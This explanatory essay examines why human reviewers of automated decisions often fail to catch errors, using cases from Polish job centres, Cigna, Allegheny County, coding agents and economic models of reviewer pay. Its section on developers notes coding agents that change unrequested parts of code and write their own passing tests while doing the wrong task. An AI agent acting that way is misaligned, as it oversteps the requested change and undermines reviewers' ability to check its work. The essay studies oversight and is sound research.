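Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period every shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. She thought simulators were limited, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and that training should therefore teach general problem-solving. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least experience on the job. An employer whose system hardly ever fails may find that expense hard to justify.

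Doctors have made similar proposals. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, called for periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. They also want hospitals to measure doctors' performance both with and without AI, a check that would have exposed the accounting firm's problem early. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommended AI-free sessions for trainees, who might otherwise learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps.

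The evidence on whether such practice works is mixed. The difference between short-haul and long-haul pilots suggests that it helps with physical skills, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can help maintain thinking skills. But in their own experiment, the seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments handled the failures no better than the other nine. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar faults, which would not prepare a pilot for a new one. A hospital that tested its reviewers on the same few known AI errors every year might likewise fail to prepare them for new ones.

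The Polish doctors already worked without AI on some days, as the letter writers recommend. They did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period without it. If AI did reduce their detection rate, working unaided in almost half of these procedures did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors did a similar mix of colonoscopies with and without AI and kept their skills, but the Norwegians, who did an average of more than 130 colonoscopies each with AI before giving it up, also kept theirs. None of these studies compared doctors who regularly worked without AI with similar doctors who always used it, so a hospital choosing between one AI-free day a week and one a month would have to guess.

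## What happens when office staff approve automated decisions in bulk?

Even reviewers who still have the skill to check a machine's decisions need time to do so. Clerks and caseworkers may go through hundreds of similar cases with a few minutes or even seconds for each, while their managers count how many they finish. Approving the software's decision often takes one click, while overriding it may require a written explanation or a supervisor's approval.

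Suppose a clerk has eight hours for 240 cases, or two minutes each, and must spend ten minutes justifying every change to an automated decision. Twelve changes would take two hours, leaving a minute and a half to read each case. The more errors the clerk corrects, the less time they have to find others. A colleague who approves everything finishes early and looks more productive in the manager's figures.

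### Job centres in Poland

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The software combined data the office already held with answers to 16 questions, which a clerk known as a client counsellor entered after an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of people fell into the third profile and could get almost no help, and nobody could appeal.

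Counsellors could change a profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. About half of the counsellors had never done it. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so a counsellor who changed profiles at the average rate would have changed one or two. Later research found a higher share of changes, but still below 4%.

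Changing a profile took counsellors more effort than accepting the software's result, which required no explanation. A counsellor who made a change had to type in a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and saw a warning on the screen that the system registered every change. Counsellors also had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less.

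Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that the counsellors were critical of the software but reluctant to overrule it, partly because of government policy and the way their offices worked. *How Context Matters*, an article on the same system, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines, and neglected the conditions in which those people work. A counsellor who saw that a profile was wrong but let it stand to avoid writing a justification would have the same catch rate as one who noticed nothing.

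Counsellors could also influence the result before it appeared, through how they asked questions and which answers they ticked. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The official figure therefore understates how much counsellors shaped the results, and a low override rate is weak evidence on its own. This hidden influence was not necessarily good oversight. The third profile meant losing almost all help, and because the software recorded the altered answers as ordinary ones, nobody could check later whether the counsellor had been right.

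It is also hard to say what a correct profile would have been, so nobody can calculate how many errors the counsellors missed. The ministry had tuned the scoring to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, without testing whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding work.

The ministry presented the system as objective, in contrast to its staff's subjective judgement, and refused to disclose the algorithm until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. Its handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile when a person's attitude did not match their answers, which suggests the ministry saw the override mainly as protection against dishonest claimants rather than as a way to correct the software. The government withdrew the system in 2019 after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that it violated data protection rules.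 The tribunal ruled on how the government had authorised the use of personal data, so it did not settle whether the counsellors' review had worked.

### Doctors at Cigna

In many US states, a company doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, therefore needed doctors to sign its denials even when software had picked out the claims. The software, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checks each test or treatment against a list of the conditions for which Cigna considers it appropriate. Cigna can pay matching claims automatically, and its doctors sign denials for the rest.

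In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents about these reviews. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Doctors could sign denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Each month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

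One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, had persistent bone pain, and the test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although doctors diagnose a deficiency by testing for it. An outside doctor then read his records and decided the test was justified, and Cigna paid.

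If the reported figures are right, having doctors examine each claim would have removed much of the financial benefit. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review could cost.

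Patients could still appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Appeals would therefore have corrected few of the mistakes the doctors missed, unless patients with wrongful denials appealed far more often than others.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company also called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. According to Cigna, its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed.

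Even if that account is right, the doctors worked mostly with facts the software had already compared. If the diagnosis code didn't show why a patient needed a test, a doctor could have studied it for ten minutes without finding the mistake. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

None of this shows how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said it picked out claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. If he is right about nearly all of them, the doctors had few errors to catch. The published figures count denials but do not show how often a doctor disagreed with the software or how often an independent reviewer would have.

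Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, arguing that its doctors had only rubber-stamped the software's decisions. In March 2025 the court dismissed their claim for benefits under their insurance plans but let them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act solely in its members' interests and had violated California's unfair competition law. One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 24 August, in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October 2026 to represent everyone affected, with Cigna replying by 11 January 2027. The court had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

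### Call screeners in Allegheny County

The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County who overrode many of their software's errors also handle many similar cases. They screen calls to the county's child-abuse hotline. For each call, a screener listens to the caller's report about a child, looks up the family's history and recommends whether to investigate. Since 2016 the county has used a program that draws on public records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years.

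For a time, a technical fault caused the program to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when the fault had made it wrong, even among the highest scores, where the default was to investigate and only a supervisor could approve an exception.

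The screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the program, so they were not simply ignoring it. They used the scores but relied less on the faulty ones. Researchers can rarely observe this outside a laboratory, because they need many real errors that they can identify afterwards.

Screeners got some of their information from the caller, who might describe an injury or mention who was living in the house. The program had no data from the call. Screeners could also look at county records about the family. If those records showed a long history of serious reports but the score was low, screeners could tell that something was odd without understanding the program.

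Access to the records probably helps screeners catch some errors more than others. The study counted a score as wrong when it differed from what the program would have produced with correct inputs, and a screener who can see the records is well placed to notice incorrect inputs. But the program could also predict poorly from accurate inputs, perhaps because it gave too much weight to a family's past use of public services. The study does not show whether screeners caught those errors, and it covers only one county.

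Having independent information can also lead staff to disregard good advice. In *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a score. Caseworkers who disagreed with the software said that it put too much emphasis on the past and lacked context, though they did not object to such software on principle. These workers were clearly not rubber-stamping the scores, but workers who always keep to their own view will reject correct scores as readily as wrong ones, and families will get much the same decisions as they would without the software.

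### Do officials trust a machine more than an expert?

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) looked for two possible biases, automation bias and what they call selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with 605 and 904 participants and a third with 1,345 civil servants.

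Three experiments tested for automation bias by giving people a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants were told that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Similarly, in medicine, wrong advice did about equal harm whether physicians thought it came from a machine or a person. The experiments do not show that officials are good at resisting bad advice, because officials might defer too much to both sources.

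In the second experiment, participants followed the advice more often when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, again whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The effect may also have been weaker than it first appeared, or the civil servants may have answered more carefully because they knew what people expected of them after the scandal.

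If reviewers do follow advice selectively, an average catch rate could hide serious unfairness. Suppose they correct half of the errors that harm people from the majority and a fifth of those that harm a minority. If both groups face the same number of errors, the overall catch rate would be 35%, and an office that tracked only that figure would not see that its reviewers protect the majority much better.

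The officials in the experiments were asked for considered answers about invented cases. They had no queue to clear and no monthly scorecard, so the results provide little evidence of how they would behave when approving decisions in bulk.

### Developers who check software agents

Software developers now face a similar volume problem because software agents can write code much faster than a person can read it. A software agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a programming task by itself, for example by editing files and running tests.

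For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents. Most had at least seven years' programming experience, and most used agents every day. Before an agent started work, they put a good deal of effort into setting limits on what it could do, agreeing a plan with it and dividing large tasks into small ones, but they rarely watched it while it worked.

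Afterwards, the developers often relied on shortcuts to check the agent's work. Some judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others looked at whether the code passed its tests, or skimmed a summary of the changes. When they worked with unfamiliar tools, they tended to trust the agent because they had little basis for questioning it. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit".

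Unlike Cigna's doctors, developers can run tests to check quickly whether the output works. But if an agent misunderstands the task and also writes the tests, the code may pass them all and still do the wrong thing. Several of the developers pointed out that this shortcut depends on the quality of the tests, and one wanted people to take full responsibility for reviewing them.

Another developer read every line of code meant for a larger system. Colleagues would ask him in meetings exactly how it worked and base decisions on his answers. Others paid less attention to prototypes that nobody would depend on. People therefore reviewed the same technology very differently, depending partly on whether anyone would question them about it.

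Correcting an agent also creates more work for the developer. When a developer asks it to fix one mistake, the agent may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again. As in the Polish job centres, the person who finds a problem has to spend extra time on it, though here the extra work comes from how the agent behaves rather than from a rule.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a volume of code that nobody could read in full. The shortcuts may be necessary, but that doesn't show that they work. The interviews record what developers said they did, and nobody measured how many faults they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same technology company as the researchers, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would leave more to review at the end and make it riskier not to watch the agent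 while it works.

One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. An experiment on a clerical task suggests some caution about relying on such agreement. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight versions of a GPT-4o system sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. On 191 questions, about a fifth of those on which all eight versions agreed, their shared answer differed from the one human coders had chosen. Two agents built on different models might share fewer mistakes than eight versions of one model, but their agreement still wouldn't prove the answer correct.

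Yorke's experiment also shows how an office can limit its reviewers through the rule that selects their cases. Many organisations would like software to handle the easy cases and send people the doubtful ones. Yorke applied the same rule to all eight versions, marking an output for human review if its confidence score was below 0.99. The rule marked 0.9% of outputs from one version and 41% from another, even though the versions were about equally accurate.

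At the lower figure, a reviewer would receive about 11 of the 1,200 outputs, while more than 350 differed from the human coding. Even by correcting every error they saw, the reviewer could catch at most about 3% of those errors. At the higher figure, the reviewer would have nearly 500 outputs to read and might have to hurry. No people took part in this stage of the experiment, and the score did not reliably measure whether an answer was right. But a manager who bought such a system could easily overlook the setting that determined how many errors a reviewer could correct.

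### What the Allegheny screeners had

The Polish counsellors, the Cigna doctors and the Allegheny screeners all had some authority to disagree with the software, but their working conditions differed.

| | Polish job centres | Cigna | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence beyond the software's result | A short interview with the person | By Cigna's account, the claim's codes, the coverage policy and other basic information | The caller's report and the family's records |
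| Time | 5.2 minutes per interview on average in December 2014 | 1.2 seconds per denial, which Cigna disputes | Enough to take the call and look up the family |
| Cost of disagreeing | A written justification, open to ministry inspection | Extra time, with a monthly scorecard on speed | A supervisor's approval for exceptions at the highest scores |
| What reviewers did | Changed 0.58% of profiles | Denied more than 300,000 claims in two months | Followed faulty scores less often than correct ones |

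Only the Allegheny researchers knew which outputs were wrong, so the last row can't show how often each group caught errors. The counsellors and doctors may have approved mostly sound decisions. Still, some explanations fit the three cases better than others.

Requiring an extra step to disagree does not seem to be enough to stop people from correcting errors. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval for some of their exceptions and still made them. The supervisor could discuss the child with them, whereas a Polish counsellor had to write an explanation for a distant ministry that might question it later. This difference may affect whether staff correct errors, although no study has tested it directly.

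Staff probably need independent evidence to oversee automated decisions, and Cigna's doctors seem to have had little of it. But the chance to gather evidence was not enough in Poland, where counsellors met each person and could have learned a great deal about them. They had about five minutes, and spent much of that filling in the software's questionnaire.

The clearest difference between the Allegheny screeners and the Cigna doctors is that the screeners had to understand each case to do their job. They listened to the caller and read about the family anyway, so checking the program's score took little extra effort. To check a decision, a Cigna doctor would have had to open a file that the process was designed to keep closed. The careful developer is more like the screeners, because he had to know the code well enough to answer his colleagues' questions.

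A profession or union can secure a role for human reviewers without securing the conditions they need to oversee decisions. State rules gave doctors the final say over medical denials at Cigna, but the company decided what they saw, how quickly they could sign and what it measured each month.

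## Does the reason a reviewer is kept change how carefully they check?

Cigna's monthly scorecards showed its doctors how fast they worked but left out how many mistakes they found. An employer who keeps a reviewer mainly to satisfy a law or a union contract also has little reason to count mistakes, because the reviewer meets the requirement just by signing. Economic theory predicts that such a reviewer will check very little. It also predicts that keeping any reviewer attentive, whatever the reason for employing them, gets more expensive as the AI improves.

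### The rising price of attention

Checking takes effort every time but changes the result only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is rarely wrong, a reviewer paid for good results can earn nearly as much by approving everything, so the employer has to offer much more pay to make checking worthwhile. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox, in a 2025 paper of that name.

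The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative explains that a company may respond by delaying the AI, running it without a reviewer and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Any of these can be rational even when a careful person and a good AI would do best together. If the law requires a reviewer, the company can't run the AI alone, but it can get much the same result by paying someone just to be there.

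Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the reviewer chooses a level of effort *e* between 0 (submitting whatever the AI produced) and 1 (catching every error). The catch rate *q*(*e*) and the cost to the reviewer *c*(*e*) both rise with effort, and each further bit of effort costs at least as much as the last. The employer cannot see effort, so it pays according to results.

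Suppose first that pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs and that the reviewer doesn't mind risk. To sustain the effort the employer wants, the average payment per output must be at least *C*/*p*, where *p* is the AI error rate and *C* is a constant that depends on that level of effort. Halving the error rate doubles this minimum.

More complex schemes have the same problem. Yin and colleagues show that if pay depends only on which final outputs are correct, the cost of sustaining a reviewer's effort grows without limit as the error rate, *p*, approaches zero. This holds for random spot checks, bonuses for reaching an accuracy target and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. But the minimum cost they prove for these schemes rises more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p* if the reviewer doesn't mind risk. This minimum only triples when the error rate falls from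 10% to 0.1%, although the true cost may rise faster.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Let the catch rate equal effort, so *q*(*e*) = *e*, and let effort cost the reviewer *e*²/2. The employer pays a reward *R* for each correct output. An output is correct if the AI was right or if the reviewer caught its error, so the reviewer expects to gain

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate *pR* and cost at the rate *e*, so the reviewer does best by choosing *e* = *pR*, up to the maximum of 1. The table shows what it takes to get an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the errors.

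| AI error rate | Reward needed per correct output | Average pay per output | Errors corrected in 10,000 outputs | Pay per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 500 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 50 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 5 | 999,500 |

The reviewer's effort costs only 0.125 per output in every row. The employer's total payment grows because it also includes the reward for every output the AI got right by itself.

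In the model, a reviewer who earns a fixed wage for being present has *R* = 0, makes no effort and catches nothing. This rubber-stamping results from how the reviewer is paid, not from the reason for the post. A reviewer hired purely to catch errors would also rubber-stamp on a flat salary, and a radiologist whose job depends on a licensing rule could still earn a bonus for finding cancers. The reason for keeping a reviewer matters here only if it affects what the employer rewards.

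The reason a reviewer is kept may well affect how carefully they check. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, argue that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose careful work always succeeds, passable work fails one time in ten, and a worker needs 1 more in expected pay to make the extra effort. The firm must then pay at least 10 for a success to get careful work. If AI widens the gap in effort so that the worker needs 1.5 more, the firm must pay at least 15. At some point the firm may settle for a narrow, low-paid job that asks only for passable work, even if careful work would be worth more overall. A law that protects a reviewer's post but not its content leaves the employer free to narrow the job in this way.

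### Paying for errors instead of accuracy

The theorems apply to pay that depends only on whether the final output is correct. An employer could instead pay for each AI error that the reviewer corrects. In the example, with an error rate of 0.1%, a payment of 500 per corrected error would again produce an effort of 0.5. The reviewer would earn it about once in 2,000 outputs, so the employer would pay an average of 0.25 per output instead of almost 500. But somebody would have to confirm each correction, and few people would want their income to depend on such rare events.

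Yin and colleagues propose paying for seeded errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of cases, ρ, and pays a bonus *b* each time the reviewer corrects one. As long as the reviewer can't tell seeded errors from real ones, the chance of a bonus makes every output worth checking. In the same example, a reviewer who doesn't mind risk chooses

*e* = ρ*b*

The reviewer's effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If 5% of outputs contain a seeded error and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong once in ten cases or once in a million. The bonuses cost 0.25 per output on average, and the reviewer earns one about every 40 outputs.

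The model assumes that reviewers never override a correct output. If the only choices are to approve or reject, a real reviewer could earn every bonus by rejecting everything, so an employer would also have to reward people for leaving correct outputs alone.

A smaller reward is also enough to keep reviewers attentive when they know where the AI is weak. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, but all its errors fall within an identifiable tenth of the cases. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a reward of 5 is enough there, and nobody has to check the rest. The Wharton initiative therefore recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

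### Conscience, pride and liability

The model omits motives other than money. Suppose a reviewer with a flat salary cares about each prevented error as much as about a payment of *v*. Effort is then *pv*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, so it shrinks as errors become rarer, just as it does with pay. If *v* is 5, effort is 0.5 when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and 0.05 when it is wrong in 1%. Caring about patients may therefore not be enough to keep a radiologist searching scans that are almost all clear.

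Someone who takes pride in careful work, and gets satisfaction from reading every scan properly, has a reason to do so even if none of the scans contains a mistake. Gans's *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* starts from the observation that workers sometimes give unpaid time to tasks they enjoy. A profession that teaches its members to value thoroughness could sustain effort where pay for accuracy cannot, which would be an argument for keeping professionals in the loop. The argument is weaker for work that people find dull, and many would rather write a letter than check one that software has drafted.

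The Wharton initiative thinks professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but gives no measurements to support this. The vigilance research gives some support, since even radiologists, whose profession values thoroughness, miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare.

Liability can also be a strong motive. In Yin and colleagues' model, an employer cannot fine the reviewer, but in practice a court can make a doctor pay for a missed cancer, and a licensing board can end the doctor's career. In the example, a penalty works like a reward of the same size for catching the error, so an error rate of 0.1% requires a penalty of 500. If an effort of 0.5 costs a radiologist the equivalent of $1 per scan, that penalty is about $4,000, or about $13,000 at David Lubarsky's rate of three wrong negatives in 10,000. A malpractice claim could easily cost more, so the paradox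 may be much weaker for doctors who expect to face consequences for a missed cancer. A benefits clerk who never hears about a wrong refusal faces no comparable penalty.

Even a reviewer who bore all the consequences of a missed error would sometimes be right not to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. If it takes five minutes on average to look for an error, ten minutes to fix it and 600 minutes to deal with it later if nobody finds it, checking isn't worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. With three errors in 10,000, a missed error would have to create about 280 hours of work to justify any checking. A missed cancer is surely worse than that, but a clumsy sentence in a routine letter is not, so a reviewer who approves the letter without checking it may have judged the stakes correctly.

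### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check less when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform, at an average of about $40 an hour, to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview based only on their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

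He assigned the recruiters at random to work alone or with one of three AI systems, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. Everyone could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They got feedback on the first 12 applicants, which were practice, but not on the 32 that counted. The table shows his estimates, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
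|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Weaker | about 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Better | about 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer on each application than those working alone. This fits the theory that people put in more effort when they expect more errors. But those with the better AI spent about as long as those working alone, so the experiment supports the idea that a poor AI increases effort more strongly than the idea that a good one reduces it. The groups also clicked to reveal about the same amount of information about each applicant, so the extra time may have gone into thinking rather than gathering evidence.

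Recruiters with the weaker AI made only one percentage point more correct decisions than those with the better one, a difference that could easily be chance. They also did better on a ten-point score that took their confidence into account, but that result was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this second difference would replicate. He also notes that the two groups read slightly different descriptions of their AI. One AI was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have affected people more than the accuracy figures did.

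The recruiters did not oversee the better AI well. It would have been wrong about 15% of the time on its own, but the recruiters' decisions were wrong about 26% of the time. With the weaker AI, review left the error rate almost unchanged at about 25%. Even recruiters who were told their AI was right in more than 99% of cases rejected about 15% of its recommendations, all of which were correct, although they had a financial reason to accept them.

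Experienced recruiters seemed to rely more on their own judgement. Compared with recruiters working alone, they gained about three points of accuracy from the weaker AI, while less experienced recruiters gained almost nothing. With the perfect AI, the experienced group gained 11 points and the others 17. These subgroup figures are imprecise, but they suggest that experts' independence is useful when the AI is poor and limits how much they gain when it is excellent. Dell'Acqua did not ask whether the experts overrode the AI to defend their standing or because they trusted their own judgement.

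### Does being held accountable help?

People may not notice that they are being inattentive, although economic theory treats inattention as a way to save effort. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with a computer missed many of the events it failed to announce, but they reported trying just as hard as students without one. They also underestimated the computer, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

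Some theories give reason to hope that distrust of AI will keep reviewers careful. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a model in which people who overrate an AI cut their effort too far, so a more capable AI can produce worse results. When people underrate the AI, they put in extra effort, and results still improve as it becomes more capable, but more slowly. Dell'Acqua's model goes further, predicting that distrust never makes decisions worse, but only because he assumes that anyone who makes an effort finds the right answer. A profession that looks down on AI might produce careful reviewers, but Skitka's students show that a low opinion of a machine is not enough.

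Making people answer for their work seems to help in some settings. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people who had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their results.

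In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable during simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, likewise found less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

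Pilots already answer to their airline, their regulator and their passengers, so the experiment may have added little accountability. That would explain why the students changed their behaviour and the pilots did not. The link between feeling accountable and checking carefully is harder to interpret, because the researchers found it only when they looked back through the data, and pilots who feel accountable may simply be more careful people.

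If feeling responsible does make people more careful, a reviewer's beliefs about why they have the job could affect how carefully they check. A nurse who thinks patients depend on her check may feel responsible for it. She may not if everyone on the ward treats her signature as a formality, even if she would take the blame for a mistake. None of these experiments tested this, because they varied whether people had to answer for their work, not why they had the job.

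### When experts feel replaced

Professionals often define themselves by the judgements they make, so a machine that takes over those judgements threatens their identity as well as their income. In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) studied a large bank in Germany that let an AI decide on consumer loans of up to $100,000. They interviewed 39 loan consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people from the company that supplied the system.

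Consultants still met customers, entered their details and told them the result, but could not overrule it, so they were not humans in the loop in the strict sense. The case is still useful because the bank kept some of its staff partly for social reasons. Automation had left it with too many reception and service staff, and it preferred to keep them because it saw itself as a responsible local employer. With the AI, it could make some of them loan consultants after a short training course.

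These newcomers liked the system. When it refused a loan, they showed the customer the result and treated the decision as the system's responsibility. One was pleased that the system made the decision because "you can't actually make mistakes". A person with that attitude would probably be a poor reviewer, though the newcomers also lacked the expertise to recognise a bad decision and the authority to change one.

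The experienced consultants felt demoted. They had once decided on loans themselves, and one now described the job as that of a "data entry assistant". They told the interviewers that they gave better advice than the newcomers, and they put more energy into selling other products, where they still had some influence. Some also falsified data to change the AI's decisions. For example, the system tended to refuse people who had recently moved to Germany, so a consultant could record one year of residence as two to get the loan approved.

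These overrides were secret, much like those of the Polish counsellors who ticked a false answer for homeless people. One consultant said he might override the machine for a customer who seemed nice, and perhaps subconsciously "to get back a certain capability". This is the clearest evidence that experts sometimes override a machine partly to regain importance.

Nobody checked whether the altered decisions were better. Some customers may have been reliable borrowers whom the AI had wrongly refused. But the bank had blamed its earlier high default rate on consultants' inconsistent personal judgements, and defaults fell after the AI took over. That makes it doubtful that liking a customer was a good reason to overrule the AI.

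Strich and colleagues describe a study by Nelson and Irwin in which librarians at first disparaged internet searching and later made it part of their expertise. In another study they discuss, doctors and nurses felt threatened by electronic health records, and how they adapted depended on how much control they had over the system. The bank's consultants had no control over theirs, and some falsified data. If they had been openly allowed to override the system, they might have had less reason to do this, and the bank could have seen which of their changes were right.

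### Three ways a threatened expert might behave

A radiologist who thinks AI is about to take over the job might check more carefully, to show that people still find things the machine misses. The evidence for this is weak. Strich and colleagues recorded experienced loan consultants claiming to be better than the system and the newcomers, but did not measure how well they judged loans. In some experiments, experienced radiologists and pathologists resisted bad advice better than beginners did, but their skill explains this at least as well as their pride does.

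The radiologist might instead lose interest. The behavioural scientist Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, notes that people become less motivated and feel less responsible when they lose control over the outcome. He worries that AI will affect professionals more than earlier machines affected craftsmen, because a weaver who no longer made cloth could still judge its quality, whereas AI takes over the judging itself. The newcomers at the bank gladly handed responsibility to the system, but they had never made loan decisions, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how a displaced expert would act.

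Or the radiologist might override correct results. Hallsworth conjectures that professionals who have lost the interesting part of their job might start to find fault with the AI out of boredom, mischief or ill will. The falsified loan applications make this more plausible. Dell'Acqua's recruiters show that professionals will reject correct advice even when it costs them money, but not that they do it out of resentment.

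Of these three responses, overriding has the best direct evidence, but that evidence comes from interviews at a single bank. Nobody knows how common overriding is. The same person might also respond differently over the years, as the librarians did.

### Job security

A secure job could make a reviewer more or less careful. It protects reviewers who disagree with the software when their manager would rather have quick approvals, but also those who approve everything when their manager wants errors caught.

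The effect should therefore depend on the employer. At a company that discourages overrides, a protected reviewer can safely correct a mistake that a temporary worker would let through. At an airport that keeps screeners' detection scores and acts on them, protection would remove one reason to stay alert. Unions tend to stress the first possibility and employers the second, and each may be right about different workplaces. None of the experiments described here varied job security. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were freelancers on a one-hour contract, so they had no job security.

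Researchers do not appear to have directly varied the reason a reviewer is kept, either. A fairly simple first experiment could have everyone check the same AI outputs for the same pay, but tell half that a contract requires a human reviewer and the other half that earlier reviewers had caught serious errors. Comparing the two groups' catch rates and false override rates would show whether believing that a job is a formality makes people treat it as one. It would not show how that belief affects someone over ten years in the job.

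## Do results get worse when the reviewer is removed?

The most direct way to test a reviewer whose role is disputed is to remove them and see whether results get worse. Telling reviewers different things about why they have the job could show whether they check more carefully, but not whether results would be worse without them.

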